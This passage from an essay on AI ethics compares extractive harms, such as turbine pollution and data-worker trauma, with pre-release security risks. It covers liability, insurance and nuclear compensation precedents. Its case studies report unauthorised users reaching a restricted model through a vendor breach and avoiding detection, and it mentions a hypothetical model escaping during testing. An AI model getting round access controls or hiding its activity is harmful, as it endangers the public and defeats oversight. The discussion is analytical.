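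This reply shows how a risk could be a harm, but it may imply that few risks are harms. Whether thieves will get into a data centre depends on their skills, their plans and the flaws in its defences. An ideal reasoner might know enough about these to be sure that the thieves would fail. The developer would then have imposed no risk, however careless it had been, and nobody could have known this when deciding how well to protect the weights.

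Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, thinks that whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm depends on the kind of probability involved. Regulators often use frequencies, such as the share of exposed people who fall ill. Adler sees no moral basis for this practice and argues that a risk can set back a person's welfare only if it is understood as a degree of belief. Frequencies are also of limited use for process risks. Researchers can estimate how many people die at a given level of air pollution, but they had no record from which to calculate how often thefts of a developer's weights lead to an attack, because no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

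### A wrong that needs no harm

Perry's position avoids most of these difficulties. People have core interests, such as life, health and freedom from pain, and secondary interests, which matter because they protect the core ones. The interest in not being at risk of injury is secondary. Perry's "strong intuition" is that setting back a secondary interest is not a harm.

People can still have a right that protects a secondary interest, because respecting the right usually keeps them from injury. The woman with the revolver violates her housemate's right without harming her. Perry compares such cases to a broken promise. If Anna promises Ben that she will turn a pirouette at noon and doesn't, and Ben never relies on the promise or finds out that she broke it, she has wronged him without harming him. In a separate paper on rights, Bowen also treats pure risks as examples of harmless wrongs.

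Placani objects that Perry simply assumes that putting someone at risk of injury damages none of their core interests, whereas attempted murder, on Placani's view, damages the victim's dignity. The objection is fair for attempted murder, but it is weaker against Perry's view of a developer with poor security, who was careless with the public but not contemptuous of it.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson treats imposing risk on others as the central moral problem. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk. An exposure can violate this right even if nobody gets hurt. Taken strictly, though, the right would bring ordinary life to a halt, because it would forbid driving, flying and lighting a stove in a block of flats. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff discuss this difficulty in *The Moral Problem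 of Risk Impositions* (2012), a survey of the field. However, a rule that allowed any risk with large enough total benefits could leave some people bearing the danger for the sake of others.

Hansson would allow exposing someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also benefits from being able to drive. It is much harder to say whether AI development is such a system. A patient may benefit from medical research done with a model that a thief could use to shut down her hospital. Hansson's test doesn't specify how much she must benefit, and a developer will be inclined to think its product is good for everybody.

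If imposing a risk can be wrong by itself, whoever imposes it may owe something even when no harm results. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend David McCarthy's theory that people are liable for the risks they impose. Under a simple version of this theory, a developer that exposed ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance of a million-dollar injury would owe each of them a dollar, or $10 million altogether, whether or not anyone got hurt.

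### Ten workers or ten million people

Suppose ten named workers are certain to suffer a serious injury, and ten million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of the same injury. None of them has agreed to the injury or the risk, and the developer can protect only one group. The expected number of injuries is ten in each group.

Two risks with the same expected number of injuries can differ in how likely they are to injure anyone, and this matters for AI. If the ten million risks are independent, as they roughly are with air pollution, there is about a 94% chance of between 5 and 16 injuries, and only about one chance in 22,000 that nobody gets hurt. A stolen model might instead create one chance in a million of an attack that injures all ten million people. Each person's risk is still one in a million and the expected number of injuries is still ten, but almost certainly nobody will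 get hurt.

On the **expected value** view, only the expected number of injuries counts, so the developer could toss a coin to decide which group to protect. If eleven million people faced the risk, it should protect them and let the ten workers suffer. Many people find this cold because they can identify the workers. But if the risks are independent, a few of the ten million will probably be injured just as badly. These are statistical victims: someone can predict roughly how many there will be, but not who they will be. A defender of expected value would say that their injuries hurt just as much, even though nobody could name them in advance.

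**Rights.** Injuring the workers would violate ten people's rights not to be injured, and benefits to other people can't make up for that. It is harder to say whether exposing the ten million to risk violates their rights. If people have rights only against injury itself, an attack that never happens violates nobody's rights. If they also have a right against risk, each of the ten million has a complaint, but someone who accepts the risks of ordinary traffic can't easily claim a strict right against a one-in-a-million risk.

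A rights view therefore usually favours the workers. Its weak point is the threshold below which a risk is too small to count. A company that imposed a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks on the same person would give that person about a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury, even though each risk fell below the threshold.

**Contractualism.** Contractualists think an action is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so a million headaches can't outweigh one death. When the outcome is uncertain, they have to decide how strong each complaint is. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges complaints *ex ante* (beforehand), discounting each by how unlikely the injury is. If the injury is worth 100 units, each worker has a complaint of 100 and each of the ten million has a complaint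 of 0.0001, so the developer should protect the workers.

In Frick's best-known example, a million children have a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand would die. Frick thinks doctors may choose the riskier vaccine because it is the better bet for every child. If they knew which thousand would die, those children could object, since death is far worse than a limp.

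This reasoning wouldn't allow a company to draw lots among ten million people and then injure the ten losers. Frick requires each step of a plan to be justifiable to everyone when it is taken, and after the draw, each of the ten losers has a full complaint against being injured.

Critics object that the strength of a complaint depends too much on what people happen to know. If the ten people who will get hurt share a gene that nobody has tested for, a blood test would raise each of their complaints from 0.0001 to 100 without changing anything about their bodies. A company might therefore prefer not to run the test. Rüger argues that Frick's case for giving identified people priority in principle is unsound.

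If each of the ten million people faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury, the expected number of injuries would be 10,000, but Frick's method would still favour the ten workers because each complaint would be only 0.1. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that it is sometimes better to prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people than certain harm to a few. The risk of a stolen model causing a mass attack is of this kind.

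Other contractualists judge complaints *ex post*, by what people actually suffer. With ten million independent risks, someone will almost certainly have a complaint of 100, as strong as any worker's. But almost any large activity eventually kills somebody, so a strict version of this view would rule out air travel.

The ten workers and the ten million are a poor match for extractive harm and process risk, though the comparison is natural, because some extractive harms are statistical too. The deaths that Qiang and colleagues estimated from the Southaven turbines are an example. An *ex ante* contractualist might therefore give a named data worker's trauma priority over all of those deaths, although both are extractive harms.

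### One heading or two

Finkelstein and Oberdiek would count both notions as harm if people don't want the risk or if it takes away safe options. On an expected-value view, both are also expected harm, in larger or smaller amounts. Stefánsson's defence would group them together only where a real chance of injury remains after an ideal reasoner has considered every fact.

Perry, Rowe and Bowen distinguish extractive harms from pre-release risks. They count a child's asthma as a harm, but not the mere risk from a stored model that nobody steals, though imposing that risk can still be wrong. Placani also separates the two in most cases, because developers rarely aim to hurt anyone. Frick's contractualism instead distinguishes people with strong complaints from people with weak ones, and extractive harms can give rise to either kind of complaint.

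Hansson's right against risk applies equally to the stored model and the turbine exhaust. It does little to help a data worker who loses pay while waiting for tasks, because her loss is certain.

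## Costs imposed without consent as the common ground

People who disagree about whether a risk is a harm can still agree that a company shouldn't impose costs on strangers without their consent. This objection applies to a badly guarded model as much as to a gas turbine, so it is the strongest candidate for what process risks and extractive harms have in common.

Researchers on both sides already use the economic term "externalities". METR wrote that possessing a powerful model can create externalities, and Thomas and colleagues wanted checks on AI to consider "the externalities that arise upstream". *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists data centres' use of water and electricity, the taking of personal data, and catastrophic risk from the most advanced models in a single table of possible externalities.

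The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. A factory pays for its coal but not for its neighbours' bad lungs, so its goods are too cheap and it makes too many of them. To an economist, this is mainly a waste of resources. Calling it a wrong takes a moral argument, which might go like this:

1. Developers gain from building AI models.
2. Part of the cost of building them falls on other people.
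3. Those people did not agree to bear the cost and cannot refuse it.
4. Imposing a cost on people who have not agreed and cannot refuse needs a justification.
5. Therefore, extractive harm and pre-deployment process risk are one kind of wrong.

Weil (2024) makes a large part of this argument about dangerous models in *The limits of liability*. Weil writes that AI developers and their customers get most of the benefits, while most of the risk falls on "third parties who have no choice in the matter". The same argument could also apply to the neighbours of the Southaven turbines, who are exposed to the exhaust.

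Having no choice matters because companies have some market incentive to protect customers, who can stop buying a dangerous product, but outsiders have no such power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) groups accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders. Its examples of harm to outsiders include a waste plant that regularly leaks small amounts of toxins and an AI model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes.

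Few people would dispute that developers expect to gain from building AI, or that outsiders bear some of the burdens. Even someone who denies that risk is itself a harm can accept that it makes people afraid and leads them to take precautions. The claim that outsiders have not consented to these burdens is much more open to dispute.

### Data workers signed a contract

An externality falls on people outside a deal. Dahlman, in *The Problem of Externality*, describes externalities as what still needs correcting after people have made all their voluntary contracts. By that definition, a data worker's low pay is not an externality, because it is a term of the worker's contract. Thomas and colleagues use the word more loosely when they write that AI supply chains "externalise labour costs" to poorer countries.

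Having no decent alternative doesn't by itself invalidate a worker's consent. A patient with appendicitis has no decent alternative to surgery, yet her consent is valid. If bad alternatives made consent worthless, hiring a desperate person would always wrong them, however good the pay.

Weak bargaining power helps explain why workers accept unfair terms from an employer. But that complaint is exploitation, which concerns a deal the worker made, and a child who breathes turbine exhaust made no deal. The argument could cover both cases by requiring agreement "on fair terms", but it would then combine two different complaints, exploitation and lack of consent, and only lack of consent applies to a hospital patient threatened by a stolen model.

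The original argument applies to some of the harms of data work, such as trauma from pictures that nobody had warned the worker about. Harm can also spread to people who never signed a contract, such as a family that has to care for a traumatised worker. However, the argument does not cover the central complaint about pay.

### Can a town agree to a data centre?

Consent is easiest to get when few people are involved. An article from the Cato Institute gives the example of a paper mill whose chemicals spoil a river for a hotel downstream. Suppose dumping saves the mill $100,000 a year and costs the hotel $150,000. If the hotel has a right to clean water, the mill won't buy its permission, because that would cost more than dumping saves. If the mill has a right to dump, the hotel can pay it $120,000 a year to stop. The river ends up clean either way, without any tax or regulation.

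This is the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. It doesn't settle who ought to pay, since the hotel is $120,000 poorer if the mill has the right to dump. The consent argument assumes that the people who bear a cost had a right to be free of it. That is plausible for clean air, but judges and authors still disagree about whether novelists have a right to keep their books out of training data.

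A developer can't negotiate separately with everyone in a town, because any resident could refuse to agree without a very large payment. Instead, an elected council usually decides for everybody, including residents who voted against its members. The council's approval is weaker than personal consent, but it still counts to some degree if the council knew what it was approving and could have refused.

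It carries much less weight if the people affected can't vote for the people who decide. Mississippi's regulator ruled on the Southaven turbines, but most people in the worst-affected area live in Tennessee.

Governments can sometimes reduce a cost instead of asking everyone to accept it. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* explains that households may also have to pay for power lines and plants if a data centre uses less electricity than the utility planned for. Ohio therefore requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This makes households less likely to have to pay for capacity that a data centre doesn't use, though they still can't veto the data centre itself.

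### Can billions of people agree to a risk?

METR objected that secret development endangers people without their "knowledge or consent". Knowledge is easier to provide than a chance to consent. A developer can publish what its models can do and how it protects them, but someone in Peru who reads this still cannot opt out of the danger.

In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment, but if billions of people could each veto a risky AI project, someone would veto almost every project, including ones that made nearly everyone safer. A developer also couldn't list everyone to ask, because someone who steals the model might choose the victims years later. Asking for a yes or no also gives people little influence over the project itself, because it doesn't offer them alternatives they might prefer, such as a smaller model or better security.

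Governments can decide for their citizens, as councils do for residents, but some of the people in danger have no say in choosing the government that could protect them. A thief could use a model stolen in California to attack a hospital in Kenya, whose patients cannot vote in American elections. Southaven has the same problem on a smaller scale. This similarity between the two kinds of harm holds even though unanimous consent is impossible.

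If nobody could get consent from everyone at risk, the lack of it doesn't show that a developer did anything unusual. The argument then depends on what would justify going ahead without consent.

### Does the argument condemn every factory?

If imposing costs on people without their consent were always wrong, most of a modern economy would be wrong. Steel mills operate without permission from each of their neighbours, and airlines without permission from everyone under a flight path.

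The argument avoids this result because it says only that such costs need a justification. A factory may have one if it keeps its emissions low, pays for the damage it does and makes things that people need. But two activities can both need a justification and both have one, in which case neither is wrong. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that the developer's justification is inadequate.

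Critics have to establish that premise case by case. This is fairly easy with the Southaven turbines that lacked pollution controls, since other turbines on the same site had them. The premise is harder to establish against a developer that guards a useful model well and lets outsiders inspect its precautions.

The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a narrower test, which *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies to AI disasters. Under this test, people are liable even without fault if they create "disproportionate, excessive risk of harm, relative to the victim's risk-creating activity". Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither is liable under the test. A hospital patient does nothing to endanger an AI company, and a child in Memphis doesn't pollute the air at Colossus 2, so both kinds of harm can meet the test. Smoke from a steel mill can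 meet it too, but the mill would only have to pay for the damage and could stay open.

*Externalities as a basis for regulation* (2016) argues that economists' treatment of externalities leaves out freedom and justice, and proposes that governments should decide whether to intervene based on people's basic interests. Asthma and an attack on a hospital would harm interests on any plausible list, but an ugly view of a factory probably wouldn't. The proposal would therefore spare many ordinary businesses from intervention while still letting governments act on both kinds of harm from AI.

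### What a price can and can't do

A developer that can't ask everyone's permission could at least pay for the damage. A **Pigouvian tax** charges a company for the harm it does to outsiders, which gives it a reason to do less of the activity or do it more cleanly. Qiang and colleagues valued the deaths they attributed to the Southaven turbines at $49 million a year, and a tax could start at that amount.

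That figure is uncertain, and using the higher emissions estimate by Gauld and colleagues would roughly quadruple it. Even an accurate tax might leave the air dirty, because a company that planned to keep a turbine for only a year or two would save money by paying the tax instead of fitting pollution controls.

An economist might call this efficient, but it would be little comfort to the people breathing the exhaust. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that tax revenue doesn't automatically go to the victims. Unless a law sends it to them, the government could spend it on something else.

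#### A danger too expensive to pay for

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage because its developer guards it poorly. The expected cost is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. Its expected liability is therefore 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The other $9 billion of the expected cost falls on the victims.

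Better security that removed the danger for $3 billion would be worth it for society, because it would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. But it would save the developer only $1 billion, so the developer would have no financial reason to pay for it. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't afford to compensate its victims in full.

A tax can avoid this problem because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong. The table is based on the assumption that any charge would disappear if the developer removed the danger.

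| Rule | What the developer expects to pay | Would it buy the $3 billion security? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after the disaster | $1 billion | No |
| The same liability, plus $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $1.2 billion | No |
| A tax based on the true 1% risk | $10 billion | Yes |
| A tax based on a mistaken estimate of 0.1% | $1 billion | No |

One advantage of liability over the tax is that a court can wait to see how much damage a model does, while a tax office has to estimate the chance of that damage in advance. If officials estimated a 10% chance, the tax would be $100 billion, and the developer would have to give up the model or close. With no record of AI disasters, officials would largely be guessing, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes the expected harm from catastrophic risk as inherently speculative.

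The insurance in the table is for $20 billion because Trout thinks insurers could cover all or most of a claim that size. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that limited assets are the industry's main problem. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each have paid $20 billion, although many of the start-ups plausibly couldn't. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep that much in cash. Trout is more worried about the race for market share and overconfident founders.

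This view is reasonable for a $20 billion accident. For the disaster in the example, only a company worth at least $1 trillion would face the whole expected cost, and even that company might be too optimistic to act on it.

Weil would make up the missing $9 billion through punitive damages, which are payments beyond what compensates the victim. Courts would award them in near misses, when a developer causes a smaller accident that it can afford to pay for. If the careless developer also had a 30% chance of causing such an accident, an extra $30 billion in damages would add $9 billion to its expected liability. If the chance were 5%, the extra damages would have to be $180 billion, more than the company is worth. The proposal therefore depends on near misses being fairly common, and Weil acknowledges that some disasters may come without one.

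*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional. It prefers a government scheme that charges developers according to the risk they pose. But it concedes that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's survival. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also notes that a bad enough disaster could leave no working courts to enforce an award.

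*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests requiring a developer to set money aside before it deploys a highly advanced system, perhaps in an escrow account that an outsider controls. For a process risk, the developer would have to set the money aside earlier, because someone could steal the system before it is deployed.

#### Taxes, liability and bans

A tax works best when officials can measure the damage, and liability works best when the company can afford to pay. When neither condition holds, a government can ban the activity or require specific precautions, such as strong security, without working out their exact value.

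A ban stops useful projects along with harmful ones. If the model in the example would bring $15 billion in benefits, society would lose an expected net gain of $5 billion by banning it. If it would bring only $8 billion, society would be better off without it, but liability alone wouldn't stop a developer that expected to collect the $8 billion and pay $1 billion. The case for a ban is strongest when a disaster could be too large for anyone to compensate. Someone who thinks people have rights against such a danger might support a ban even if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm.

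But process risks do not always need bans, and extractive harms do not always need taxes. OpenAI could easily have paid for the damage at Hugging Face. Companies that pollute can be unable to pay for the harm they cause too, and Trout cites strong evidence of this in environmental cases. Either kind of harm is difficult to price when the possible damage is too large to pay for or too uncertain to estimate.

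### Reactor accidents and uranium miners

Nuclear technology has a history of ordinary harm during production and of rare accidents, which can be enormous. The United States has separate compensation laws for the two.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners are liable for harm to the public from reactor accidents, up to a limit, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each plant carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. This makes about $16.3 billion available, and Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

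According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the limit helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money, which a lawsuit against a bankrupt company might not provide.

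The insurance has been more than enough so far. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to the most claims, with payments of about $71 million. But the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports. The insurance limit for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one plant, would be $47.8 billion.

Trout would like a similar system for AI disasters, with compulsory insurance and capped liability that doesn't depend on fault. The system would also cover events that nearly became disasters. The size of the cap would matter a lot, since a fund as large as the one for a single reactor would cover less than 2% of $1 trillion in damage.

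Uranium miners and people downwind of nuclear tests waited longer for a compensation law. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page reports that the United States carried out nearly 200 atmospheric tests from 1945 to 1962, while tens of thousands of workers mined and processed uranium. In the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* of 1990, Congress apologised to the people this had harmed and offered partial restitution "for the burdens they have borne for the Nation as a whole".

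Congress let the programme lapse in June 2024, as Cronkite News reported, and revived it in July 2025 in a tax and spending law. Eligible miners and downwinders can now get $100,000. The renewal covers uranium workers employed as late as 1990, instead of 1971, and downwinders from anywhere in New Mexico, Utah or Idaho. It also added people who became ill after living near waste from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They can get $50,000, or their out-of-pocket medical costs if those are higher. Legis1 reports more than 23,000 claims from this group.

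Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) cites an official estimate that renewing the radiation compensation program would add $49.5 billion in federal budget authority between 2025 and 2029. This is hundreds of times the amount paid to the public after the Three Mile Island accident. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that harm from routine operations can be at least as expensive as the accidents people fear.

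#### How far the comparison goes

The miners' case closely matches extractive harm, because the mine air would have been just as dangerous if none of the bombs had worked. A reactor accident is more like a process risk, because it needs both a working reactor and a failure. But it usually happens while the plant is selling electricity, whereas a process risk begins before release. The two laws also cover different parts of the nuclear industry, since the miners' compensation is mainly for work on uranium for weapons.

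The downwinders fit neither pattern neatly. Their exposure came from bombs that worked, in tests that went to plan. Testing a dangerous technology can therefore harm outsiders even without an accident.

Congress apologised both to miners, who had jobs and wages, and to downwinders, who had agreed to nothing. This suggests that a contract doesn't necessarily settle whether a worker was wronged. But many miners had not been told how dangerous the air was, so their case is better evidence that workers need to know the risks than that low pay is an externality.

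The law also covers victims who can't prove what made them ill. A downwinder has to show that she was in an affected area for long enough and later developed one of the listed diseases, but not that fallout caused it. A similar rule could help people who live near a data centre's turbines. It would also compensate some people who would have become ill anyway, and give nothing to people who were exposed but stayed healthy.

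The miners' case also weakens one possible defence of AI companies, that their value to national security excuses the harm they cause. xAI told a court that the US military relies on Grok. For uranium, Congress treated the benefit to national security as a reason for the whole country to compensate the people who had been harmed.

Lawmakers may treat the two kinds of harm unequally even though both are externalities. Congress set up a scheme for reactor accidents in 1957, when the commercial industry was just beginning, but took until 1990 to compensate people for radiation exposure that had started in the 1940s. It has extended the reactor scheme to 2065, while the fund for miners and downwinders ends on 31 December 2028. Stone (2025) objects that this leaves survivors in a cycle of uncertainty.

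Part of the difference is reasonable, because reactors will keep running and the atmospheric tests are over. But investors also wanted the reactor law because it limited their potential losses, while the government could build its bombs without compensating the miners.

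## Cases in which one kind of harm leads to the other

The two kinds of harm are sometimes more closely connected in AI than in nuclear power, where a uranium miner's lung disease doesn't make a reactor more likely to fail. In AI, a single theft can hurt data workers and endanger the public, and work meant to make a model safer can damage the health of the people who do it.

Extractive harm and process risk are distinct even when one leads to the other. Similarly, cigarettes cause both lung cancer and house fires, which is a good reason to discourage smoking, but the two still need different definitions and treatment.

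### The Mercor breach

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. Mercor told Nolan that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

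Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to contractors on 25 June, states that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. In a public update the same day, Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that there was no evidence of fraud. One lawsuit puts the number of people affected at more than 40,000, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. The two accounts could both be right, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

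Contractors filed the first lawsuits on 1 April, and HR Dive counted at least four that month in one federal court. In *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, Bindley (2026) reported at least seven class actions by 22 April. The stolen data allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Contractors also allege that Mercor monitored their computers, shared the data with clients and used interview recordings to train models. Mercor strongly disputes these claims.

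Mercor offered affected contractors two years of free credit monitoring. The monitoring can warn them if a thief borrows money in their name, but it does little about stolen facial data, which they can't change as they would a password.

The theft didn't depend on what any model could do, and it wasn't part of Mercor's plan, so it resembles the spill at a chip plant. A contractor who earned a few hundred dollars and permanently lost control of her facial data has a better case for calling the theft extractive than one who earned a comfortable living from the work for a year. The alleged monitoring would be closer to a typical extractive harm, because it would have happened routinely, even without a hacker.

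### From the breach to a restricted model

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected partners. A small group of unauthorised people began using the model the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

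One member of the group reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group also used information from the Mercor breach. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. It declined to comment to Bindley about Mercor.

| Claim | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| An intruder downloaded contractors' personal data | Mercor confirmed it |
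| The thieves took as much as four terabytes from Mercor | A hacking group claimed it |
| Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data | Contractors allege it; Mercor disputes it |
| An unauthorised group used Mythos Preview | Bloomberg reported it; Anthropic confirmed an investigation |
| Information from the Mercor breach helped the group | Bloomberg reported it |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's unnamed source claimed it |

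The headline *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) could mislead readers, because the article describes people using the model, not copying its weights.

Unauthorised access can still do harm while it lasts. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice, which limited the damage but is not very reassuring about its motives. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess, because the incident shows that the restrictions were weak but not who else got past them.

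The case barely counts as a process risk. The Mercor intruder got in at least a week before Anthropic gave Mythos to its partners, so the chain of events began before release, but the group gained access to the model on release day. The claimed access to other unreleased models would be a clearer example, if it happened.

The theft harmed contractors and, separately, helped strangers reach a dangerous model. The reports link the Mythos access to leaked information about Anthropic, not to the contractors' interviews or faces. The theft began with a corrupted software tool, and higher pay would not have prevented that. The evidence doesn't support the claim that a company endangered the public by mistreating its workers.

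### Reading about violence to make a chatbot safer

Safety work can harm workers more directly. In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, the labelling company that also worked for Meta, to label passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. OpenAI wanted a filter that could keep such material away from ChatGPT's users.

The workers, who were in Kenya, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50. Sama said that its rate also had to cover costs such as infrastructure and supervisors. Workers told TIME that the passages had scarred them. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Some workers then lost their jobs, and most of the others moved to lower-paid tasks.

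This filter mainly protected customers after release. The case therefore shows that making a product safer can harm workers, but it does not show that protecting the public from an unreleased model necessarily harms them.

A prominent Kenyan court case since then concerns people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, not those who labelled text for OpenAI. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. In December 2024, The Guardian reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. The moderators were already suing over their treatment, so the diagnoses can't establish how common the disorder is among all moderators, but they are stronger evidence of injury than interviews alone.

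In the United States, contractors who trained AI models sued Scale AI and two other companies on 17 January 2025. They say the companies didn't accurately tell them how disturbing the material would be, according to *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025). Some describe hours-long conversations in which a model kept generating follow-up questions about disturbing situations. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, advice to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, lists the injuries they allege, including depression, post-traumatic stress and "moral injury", the damage that can follow when people act against their deeply held values.

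Some of this harm may depend on how capable the model was, as with a worker who reads violent stories written by a model. The contractors' complaint about missing warnings applies however capable the model was, because a company can still warn people about a task.

In a different case, Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it wrongly treated workers as independent contractors. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that a California court has given the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers wage and hour claims, so it is weak evidence of whether a claim for psychological harm would succeed.

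#### People who play the attacker

To test whether a model will help an abuser, a red-teamer may have to write as an abuser would. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this makes the work different from reading something horrible that someone else wrote. They look for remedies in other jobs with similar demands, such as acting, therapy and war photography. An actor who plays a murderer, for example, can use a routine to leave the role behind after a performance, and a tester could do the same at the end of a shift.

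The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't measure how many testers become ill or whether the routines help them. Some employers recognise the problem. Microsoft's red team wrote in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that testers should be able to step away when they need to and have mental health support. Epstein Becker Green recommends similar measures to employers, along with advance warning and a chance to opt out. These measures wouldn't stop a company from testing its models, though it might need more testers if many opted out.

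Models could also do more of the work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained a model to be less harmful by having an AI system, instead of people, judge which of two answers was less harmful. This spares people from rating the worst answers, but it can also take paid work away from them, and the method still used hostile prompts that people had written.

### When security and labour protection conflict

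Lindner said thousands of people probably had access to Mythos at the companies Anthropic had chosen, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 2,000 people had access and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86%. With 200 people, it would be about 18%.

Developers therefore have a good security reason to give fewer contractors access, but contractors may lose work as a result. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach and later ended it as part of a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. A contractor on a Meta project could have had her data stolen by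 a hacker in March, then lost her income soon afterwards because of the security response.

Fewer outside testers would also mean fewer chances to find a model's flaws. The contractor in the Mythos case reportedly worked for a firm that evaluates models, so the access needed for safety testing also created a risk. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* contrasts relying on vendors' environments with using technical controls. Better controls could ease the conflict by limiting each tester's account to what a particular test requires, so that reducing the risk doesn't require cutting testers' jobs.

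Monitoring contractors' computers can also create a conflict. A developer might want screenshots to catch someone copying secrets, and a labelling company might want the same screenshots to check working hours. Either use intrudes on the worker and creates a collection of images that a thief can take, as the Mercor contractors allege happened to them. Taking fewer screenshots and deleting them quickly would improve both privacy and security, but would make some misconduct harder to detect.

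A confidentiality agreement that protects an unreleased model might also make a traumatised worker afraid to describe her job to a doctor or a lawyer. The agreement could explicitly allow those conversations. Secrecy also does not justify hiring people without warning them, because a company can tell applicants that a task involves descriptions of child abuse without revealing which model or customer it is for.

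Openness about suppliers creates its own security risk. If a developer publishes the names of its labelling companies, workers and unions can find out which developer the work is for, but hackers also learn which companies may hold its secrets. The Mercor breach only weakly supports this worry. The attack on LiteLLM reached thousands of companies, so the hackers behind it didn't need a list of Anthropic's suppliers. But a gang choosing among those companies afterwards might have preferred one with famous customers.

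Publishing a supplier's name and working conditions is much less risky than publishing system designs or details of unreleased projects. A developer that keeps all of this secret for security reasons makes workers give up a lot for what may be little extra protection.

### What a joint inspection could do

These cases give developers a good reason to check security and working conditions together when they hire a contractor. On one visit, an inspector could find out who can use an unreleased model, what the contractor records about its workers, and whether it warns them about disturbing material. Someone who looked only at security might recommend taking more screenshots without noticing how they would harm the workers or what a thief could do with them.

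The inspector would still need separate standards for the two kinds of harm, because Mercor could have doubled everyone's pay without preventing the hack through LiteLLM, or prevented the hack without treating contractors fairly.

A shared record of incidents would need the same separation. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists workers as the people affected and doesn't mention Mythos. A fuller entry could list the access to Mythos as a second consequence, with its own evidence and possible victims.

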